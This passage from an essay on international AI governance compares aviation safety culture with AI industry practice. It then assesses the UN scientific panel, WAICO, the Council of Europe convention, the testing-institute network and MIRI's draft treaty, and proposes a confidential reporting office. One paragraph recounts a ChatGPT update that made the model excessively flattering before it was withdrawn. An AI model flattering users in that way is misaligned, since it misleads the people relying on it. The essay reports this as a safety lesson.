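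ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues also do not measure how much mistrust comes from misunderstanding. They give examples of such misunderstandings but accept that real disagreements remain over the power of the state and the links between civilian and military research. Correcting a misunderstanding can also reduce trust, if a government learns that its rival is further ahead than it thought. Still, correcting misunderstandings takes few resources, and academics can often start while governments are not speaking to each other. In Noema's *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance*, ÓhÉigeartaigh said that American and Soviet scientists kept meeting at the Pugwash conferences throughout the Cold War.

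Participants in the study *Lost in Translation* (2026) said that AI ethics frameworks often fail outside the cultures that produced them. They blamed mismatched values, institutions that leave little room to adapt the frameworks, and unequal participation. The last two are problems of power, and a country that had no say in writing the rules may resent them even if it understands them.

### Safety culture in aviation and AI

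The phrase "safety culture" became common after the Chernobyl disaster, when nuclear experts used it to describe the habits that lead people in an organisation to give safety problems the attention they deserve. Aviation has one of the best-known safety cultures, which depends a good deal on how the industry's institutions are designed.

In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction about when to descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines.

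The US aviation regulator set up a confidential reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the body that could punish them, so NASA took over the reports in 1976. This change gave pilots a better reason to trust the scheme without requiring them to be more trusting by nature. NASA removes the names and publishes the lessons. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, though the protection does not cover crimes or accidents. People have filed more than two million reports.

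A rise in the number of aviation safety reports can mean that flying has become more dangerous or that people have become more willing to admit mistakes. An AI regulator would have the same difficulty interpreting reports, and should worry about a large developer that never reports anything.

Korean Air shows that professional habits can change without people giving up wider cultural norms such as respect for elders. In December 1999, one of its cargo planes crashed after taking off from London Stansted, killing the crew of four. The captain's instrument had failed, and the co-pilot, whose own instrument was working, did not challenge him. British investigators recommended that the airline adapt its imported teamwork training to Korean culture. Korean Air hired an American executive to reform its flight operations and has not had a fatal crash since. But the airline also had commercial reasons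 to change, because Delta and Air France had suspended their partnerships with it earlier in 1999.

AI companies have some similar practices. After a service fails, software engineers have long written "blameless" reviews, which look for causes without punishing whoever made the mistake. In spring 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering and published an account of what went wrong. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update because other tests looked good. An airline with a strong safety culture would try to give such doubts more weight.

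Sharing between companies is less developed. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, agreed in 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities and threats, but outsiders cannot see what they exchange. The public AI Incident Database relies heavily on news stories, so it mostly misses failures that stay inside a company. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law protects whistleblowers but covers only a narrow set of serious events, whereas most aviation reports concern mistakes that hurt nobody.

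Pilots are also on the plane, which gives them a personal interest in safety that AI engineers lack. An engineer who reports a problem may delay a product and lower the value of their own shares. Until May 2024, OpenAI had departing staff sign agreements under which they could lose their shares if they criticised the company. It dropped the terms after they became public. A body like NASA's reporting office, separate from any regulator and able to promise confidentiality, would remove one reason for silence, but not the risk of a lawsuit or the advantage of keeping a failure from competitors.

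### Is "culture" only another name for interests?

A sceptic could say that incentives explain these cases without culture. Pilots report mistakes because doing so protects them from punishment, Korean Air reformed to win back its partners, and diplomats parked legally once the city could take their plates. Cultural explanations can also be circular. A set of reading notes titled *Finnemore and Sikkink* argues that the two scholars explain slavery by a belief that slavery was acceptable, when the main evidence for that belief is slavery itself.

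The parking study is a good test because the incentives were nearly the same for everyone before 2002. If only interests mattered, Norwegian diplomats would have parked as badly as Egyptian ones. Fisman and Miguel found little sign that diplomats were held back by fear of trouble at home. A search of 504 European news outlets turned up 25 stories on the subject, and diplomats who got tickets early in their posting did not leave New York any sooner. Interests may explain why countries receiving American economic aid had only about half as many tickets as otherwise expected. Fisman and Miguel attribute this to goodwill, but the diplomats may also have wanted to avoid annoying a donor.

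Finnemore and Sikkink consider the choice between norms and interests a false one, because norms influence what people take their interests to be. The founders of the Red Cross, for example, planned carefully how to persuade generals that protecting the wounded was compatible with winning a war, which the generals still cared about. In response to the charge that explaining behaviour by norms is circular, Finnemore and Sikkink look for evidence of a norm apart from the behaviour it is supposed to explain, such as the excuses people make when they break it.

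Officials and companies can use culture as an excuse. A ministry that says its citizens do not care about privacy may want their data, and a developer that calls its engineers too informal for paperwork may want to avoid scrutiny. An AI governance mechanism can test such claims by removing other reasons to object. If a developer says that reporting every large training run is alien to the way its staff work, the regulator could offer software that fills in the report automatically and guarantee that competitors will never see it. If the developer then agrees, the problem was the extra work or fear of exposing secrets. If it still refuses, the regulator should ask the engineers in confidence whether they object to the reports or only their managers do.

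## Assessing the AI bodies that exist or have been proposed

Six questions about an AI body's powers and members are a better guide to what it can do than its stated aims, because nearly every such body aims at safety, fairness and benefit for all.

1. Who may inspect, and can the party under inspection refuse?
2. Who decides, and how many members does it take to block a decision?
3. What does a party lose if it breaks the rules?
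4. Who pays, and could a payer cripple the body by stopping?
5. Which states with frontier developers are in? For a treaty, ratification counts for more than signature.
6. Who regards the body as legitimate? Votes and signatures show what governments think, but reveal much less about the public.

A body should be judged partly by its purpose. A scientific panel, for example, needs information but can do its job without fining anyone. One useful way to compare bodies with different purposes is to ask what each could do if a company finished a training run above 10^26 operations and told nobody.

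The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Body | Who may inspect | Who decides | After a breach | Who pays | Frontier states | Who accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Nobody | Its 40 experts, on their own reports | No duties to break | Existing UN resources and voluntary gifts | China in favour, US against | Most UN members that voted |
| UN Global Dialogue | Nobody | Nobody; co-chairs write a summary | No duties to break | As for the panel | China in favour, US against | Most UN members |
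| WAICO | Nobody | All members, by two-thirds vote if consensus fails | No known penalty | Members, approved donors, project income | China | 38 signatories, mostly in Asia and Africa |
| Council of Europe convention | National oversight bodies | A conference of the parties | Discussion and recommendations | Mainly the Council of Europe | US signed but has not ratified; China outside | Mostly European signatories; many campaign groups object |
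| Network of testing institutes | Each institute, if the developer agrees | Members, by agreement | Nothing | Each government | US in, China out | Its members and cooperating developers |
| 20-country statement | Nobody yet | No body yet | No duties yet | No budget yet | US rejects global AI governance | The 20 governments |
| MIRI's draft treaty | The coalition's verifiers | A coalition led by the US and China | Action by members, even against outsiders | Members | Needs both; neither backs it | Some researchers and campaigners |

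### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created both bodies with one resolution in August 2025. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that the Assembly also dealt with several unrelated subjects that day. The United States did not force a vote on the AI resolution, but it forced one in February 2026 on approving the panel's members, and lost by 117 votes to 2. LexisNexis' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes Guterres calling the approval "a foundational step toward global scientific understanding of AI".

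The 40 experts serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, so Americans and Chinese can hold at most four seats in total, though most frontier developers are in the United States and China. This limit makes it hard for either government to dominate the panel, but it also means that few members are likely to have seen a frontier model being built.

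The panel's main task is to summarise existing research once a year without recommending policies. Relying on existing research is a serious weakness because AI companies leave much of what matters unpublished. If a company hid a large training run, the panel would have no right to ask for its records and would probably learn about the run from press reports.

On the climate panel (the IPCC), governments approve the summary of each report line by line. This is slow, but a government that has approved a sentence can't easily dismiss it later. The AI experts don't need governments' approval for their text, so they can work faster and write more bluntly, but governments can ignore the result more easily.

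American diplomats called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. That is exaggerated, because the panel is not allowed to make recommendations. The objection makes more sense as a worry about what might follow, since governments often agree on the facts first and later negotiate rules based on them. Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, makes nearly the opposite complaint. He writes that little of substance has happened at the UN, that neither body can produce binding rules, and that nobody there is discussing a treaty (Magliveras, 2026).

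The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026 and will meet again in May 2027. It is the most inclusive body in the table because it is open to companies, academics and campaign groups as well as governments. But each meeting lasts two days at most, and UN meetings normally run for six hours a day. If all 193 UN members spoke for three minutes each, they would use nearly ten of those twelve hours, leaving just over two for everyone else.

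The meeting takes no votes and ends with a summary by its two co-chairs. The UN plans to draw on the first two summaries when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding 2024 agreement on technology. That review is probably governments' best chance to give either body more to do. They could, for example, let the panel send developers a list of questions each year and publish the names of those that don't reply.

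### WAICO's rules and members

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed WAICO in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports a second ceremony on 31 July for Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam.

SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), from a European project that follows standards in China, lists 37 members of WAICO: 16 in Asia (counting Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and Belarus, Serbia and Georgia. It repeats a Chinese estimate that they cover nearly half of the world's territory and population, but their populations add up to about 3.3 billion, or 40% of the world total. Outlook Business' *China’s New AI Governance Body Explained*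 (2026) points out that India has stayed out. The United States and every EU country have also stayed out, and China is the only member with frontier developers.

The WAICO agreement enters into force after three ratifications. China's legislature approved it on 6 November 2026. Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman quoted by the Chinese news outlet Yicai said that China was the first to ratify and that there were 38 founding members. At that point, WAICO still needed two more ratifications to exist legally. With so many friendly signatories, these are unlikely to take long.

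Requiring only three ratifications lets an organisation start quickly but does not ensure that it will have many members. Magliveras warns that if few others ratify, WAICO could become little more than a bilateral arrangement.

WAICO's two organs are a Council of all its members, which makes decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out. The Council can meet only if two thirds of the members attend. It seeks consensus, and if that fails, a proposal passes with two thirds of the members present and voting. With 29 members, 20 would have to attend and 14 could carry a decision. (Magliveras says 13, but two thirds of 20 is slightly more than 13.) With 38 members, 26 would have to attend and 18, fewer than half the membership, could carry a decision. Magliveras also fears that in a three-member WAICO one country could decide alone. That could happen only if the other country present abstained,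 because one vote out of two is less than two thirds.

No country, including China, has a veto under these rules, so WAICO should avoid the paralysis of the Biological Weapons Convention. The other members could outvote China, but they will hesitate because China is the host and the likely source of most of the technology they hope to get.

### What WAICO can do

The agreement limits WAICO's functions to civilian AI. WAICO is meant to help members find suppliers and customers for AI, build skills, encourage open-source software, share good practice, and coordinate governance rules and technical standards. The agreement does not give it the function of monitoring compliance. If a company in a member country hid a large training run, WAICO would have no reporting rule to apply and no right to inspect the data centre.

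The omission seems deliberate. Xinhua's report of 19 July, which relies on official sources, describes WAICO as a platform for exchange and cooperation that will not place unnecessary constraints on any country's AI development. Magliveras thinks the organisation could still issue legally binding principles and guidelines without a new treaty. That may be legally possible, but the founders have given new members reason to expect that it won't issue them.

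WAICO's members will pay annual contributions based on the classes used by the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, in which richer countries pay more. WAICO may also accept money from companies, individuals and other governments, if the Council approves and the gift does not distort the organisation's purposes, and it may earn income from cooperative projects. Having several sources of income makes it less vulnerable to one member paying late, but also creates a conflict of interest. Staff who arrange AI deals, and whose budget depends partly on such projects, will have an incentive not to warn members that a supplier's product is unsafe.

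A member that wants to leave must give at least a year's notice and pay what it owes. Besides paying dues, members have few obligations they could be accused of breaking, so there is little to enforce with penalties.

WAICO's supporters emphasise representation. In Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), Xi presents WAICO as an answer to the call of the Global South, and Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, thinks it could become a leading institution. Guterres, who attended the signing, told the Shanghai conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table". He has a point, because countries such as Lesotho and Togo rarely have any influence over AI rules. WAICO gives each of them one vote, the same as China.

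Critics doubt that those votes will matter. Veronika Blablová of CEIAS, a Central European think tank on Asia, sees WAICO as a way to promote an alternative to rights-based AI governance, but says it is so far "more aspirational than impactful". Another contributor to the same collection thinks it may be a mistake to see WAICO mainly as a norm-setting body. SESEC asks whether WAICO's openness will lead to real pluralism or, in practice, to the adoption of Chinese standards.

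The standards could spread through purchases without any vote. A government that buys a Chinese system for its hospitals, trains its staff on it and uses the supplier's safety tests has adopted a set of standards, even if the Council never discusses them. American and European suppliers have the same effect on their own customers. To tell whether WAICO is different from a sales network, one could check whether its projects include competing suppliers and whether a member that rejects a Chinese product still gets training.

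Civil society has no clear place in WAICO. SESEC reports that the Council can admit non-member states and intergovernmental organisations as observers, but does not mention campaign groups or universities. A company may therefore be able to fund WAICO while a group representing people affected by the company's products cannot observe the meetings. The Council could reduce this problem through the working groups it is allowed to create.

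In Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), published eight days after the signing, Chinese legal scholar Jianyun Huang of Sun Yat-sen University argues for a much stronger WAICO that could monitor compliance and set binding safety standards. It would have a facility for testing frontier models and an advisory council in which affected communities, developers and governments had an equal voice. Huang would add these duties gradually, starting with a general treaty and negotiating separate protocols as consensus grew. The signed agreement could serve as the general treaty. But governments that joined on the promise of few constraints would have to agree to each protocol, and China would have to accept tests of its own companies' models.

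### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe's convention, by contrast, contains legal duties, but they don't bind anyone yet. Magliveras wrote in August 2026 that fewer than half of the eligible states had signed it and none had ratified it, almost two years after it opened for signature.

The number of signatures understates support for the convention. The 27 EU governments have left signing to the EU, because the AI Act already regulates most of what the convention covers. The EU would count as one of the five ratifications required, but not as one of the three that must come from Council of Europe members. Those three will have to come from the 19 members outside the EU, such as Norway, Switzerland and Britain. The lack of a single ratification from this group is harder to excuse, since the convention requires little that their laws don't already provide.

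The treaty text in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) requires each party to assess and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. People whose rights an AI system seriously affects must have a way to complain. Each party must name at least one independent oversight body with the powers, expertise and money to do its work. Parties report on their progress within two years of joining, and periodically after that, to a conference where they can make recommendations and settle disputes amicably. The treaty does not provide for fines or international inspectors.

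The convention has broad exceptions. It excludes national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Each party can choose whether to apply the convention's duties directly to private companies or to deal with them by "other appropriate measures". The convention also excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with people's rights. It would therefore probably not cover the hidden training run even if every country ratified it, because a company that is still training a model has not released it.

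Campaign groups objected to these exceptions and to how governments agreed them. Early in 2023, the negotiators moved the drafting into a government-only group at the request of the United States, which did not want outsiders to see its negotiating positions. Civil society organisations could still comment at plenary meetings, but by then governments had often settled the wording.

Supporters can answer that a stricter text would have kept out the countries that matter. The United States, Japan, Canada and Israel signed, which makes the convention the only binding AI treaty that an American government has supported. However, the concessions secured only a signature from the United States, given by the Biden administration in September 2024. The Trump administration opposes global AI rules, so US ratification is very unlikely before 2029. China took no part in the negotiations and could join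 only by invitation after the convention enters into force.

The Council of Europe has better tools for monitoring its other treaties than for its AI convention. Under its convention on violence against women, a group of independent experts visits each country, talks to campaigners as well as officials, and publishes a report. A similar group for AI could check whether a national oversight body actually employs engineers. Its visits could begin only once countries have become parties to the AI convention.

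### The network of testing institutes

Government institutes that test AI models formed an international network in San Francisco in November 2024. The founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator.

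The network comes closest to letting outsiders examine frontier AI, because some of its members test unreleased models. They do so by agreement with the developers, and the network has no powers of its own. Its members have tested the same models together in several languages and compared ways of testing AI agents. This work matters for any future treaty because two laboratories can't enforce a common limit on what models may do if they get different results from the same model.

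If an American company hid a large training run, the American institute might notice when it later tested the model and could tell the other institutes, but it would have no obligation to do either. The network would not cover a Chinese company's run.

China's absence is the network's main weakness, but it also lets testers discuss how to make a model reveal dangerous knowledge about pathogens with less fear that a rival government will use the method. Members would probably share less if China joined, so it would be more practical to invite Chinese testers to joint exercises on low-risk subjects, such as measuring errors in different languages, and keep the rest for existing members.

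The network also underrepresents poorer countries, with Kenya as the only African founder. But its small size has helped it work. Ten institutes can agree on a test in a few months, while the UN took almost six months just to appoint the members of its panel after creating it.

### A statement and a draft treaty

In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 20 countries called for an international institution for AI. Their joint statement does not give anyone the right to enter a data centre or require any company to report, so it fails the test case for now. Its value depends on whether the 20 governments follow it with a text, a host and funding.

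The 20 would not need everyone's permission to set up an institution. WAICO shows that a government with a draft agreement and a building can gather dozens of signatures in a year, though signing was easy because members were promised few constraints. The Council of Europe's members had the opposite problem, since they finished a text with real duties and then did not ratify it. If the 20 wanted an institution with real powers, they could write into the agreement a date by which each of them would ask its parliament to approve it.

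Twenty countries are about a tenth of the UN's members, well short of the third at which Finnemore and Sikkink thought a norm might begin to spread by itself. The lack of American support matters more. The 20 could still start an institution to exchange incident reports and pool money for testing, without first agreeing on limits to frontier training. Both activities would be useful to them even if the United States and China stayed out.

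MIRI's 2025 draft treaty starts with the frontier states instead. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and restrict research that could lead to superintelligence. Members would track chips and check what the chips were being used for. They could also act together against a dangerous project in a country that had not joined. The treaty is the only case in the table with a serious answer to the first three questions. The hidden run of 10^26 operations would be a hundred times the limit, and members would have several kinds of monitoring to find it.

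The low limit leaves room for algorithms to improve, though it sounds extreme because leading developers passed it years ago. The smallest groups of chips that the draft would monitor, equivalent to 16 H100s, cost about $480,000 and would need almost five years to reach 10^24 operations. Nearly everyone under inspection would therefore be a university or small company with no chance of breaking the training limit. MIRI includes these small groups of chips because hidden ones could be combined, and because they are enough for some of the research it wants to stop.

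MIRI concedes that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. It believes the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but that progress in AI could make it less effective. People who expect superintelligence to be catastrophic regard the plan's severity as a virtue, but others will object to inspections of ordinary research and to losing the medical and economic benefits of better models. The draft would also be hard to defend to the governments that joined WAICO, because two countries that had already built powerful AI would appear to be forbidding it to everyone else. Even before anyone is ready to sign the draft, negotiators can use individual articles from it, such as those on chip records or whistleblowers.

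### The cheapest component to add

None of the existing bodies would be told about the hidden training run. The cheapest way to change that would be to set up a small reporting office, and the best place for it is the network of testing institutes. Governments would send the office a short notice of every training run above an agreed size and every serious incident involving an AI system. Its staff would keep the notices confidential, warn the countries affected, and ask about runs that seemed to have gone unreported. Australia and the United States both belong to the network, so such an office might have passed on news of the Medicare breach sooner.

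The office might cost about $5 million a year, a little over twice the budget of the Biological Weapons Convention, because it would need better computer security and a duty officer at night. Governments would also have to make few political concessions. Nobody would have to admit an inspector, and ten governments could agree on a common form without a treaty, though each would need a domestic law requiring its developers to report.

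Huang points to another inexpensive practice in aviation, where a country that departs from an international standard has to notify ICAO of the difference. Huang argues that the attention of other governments then creates a culture of compliance. This probably overstates the effect of notification, since countries such as Thailand and Mexico also risked losing air routes. But a list of who follows which AI testing standard would at least show buyers and regulators where the gaps are. WAICO could adopt the same practice, and open its working groups to independent researchers and campaigners, without amending its founding agreement.

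A reporting office would lack the components that are hardest to secure. It could not punish a government that sent false notices, and it would not get China to join. Chinese officials might still exchange incident warnings with the office through the channel that the United States and China have agreed to set up, once that channel is working.
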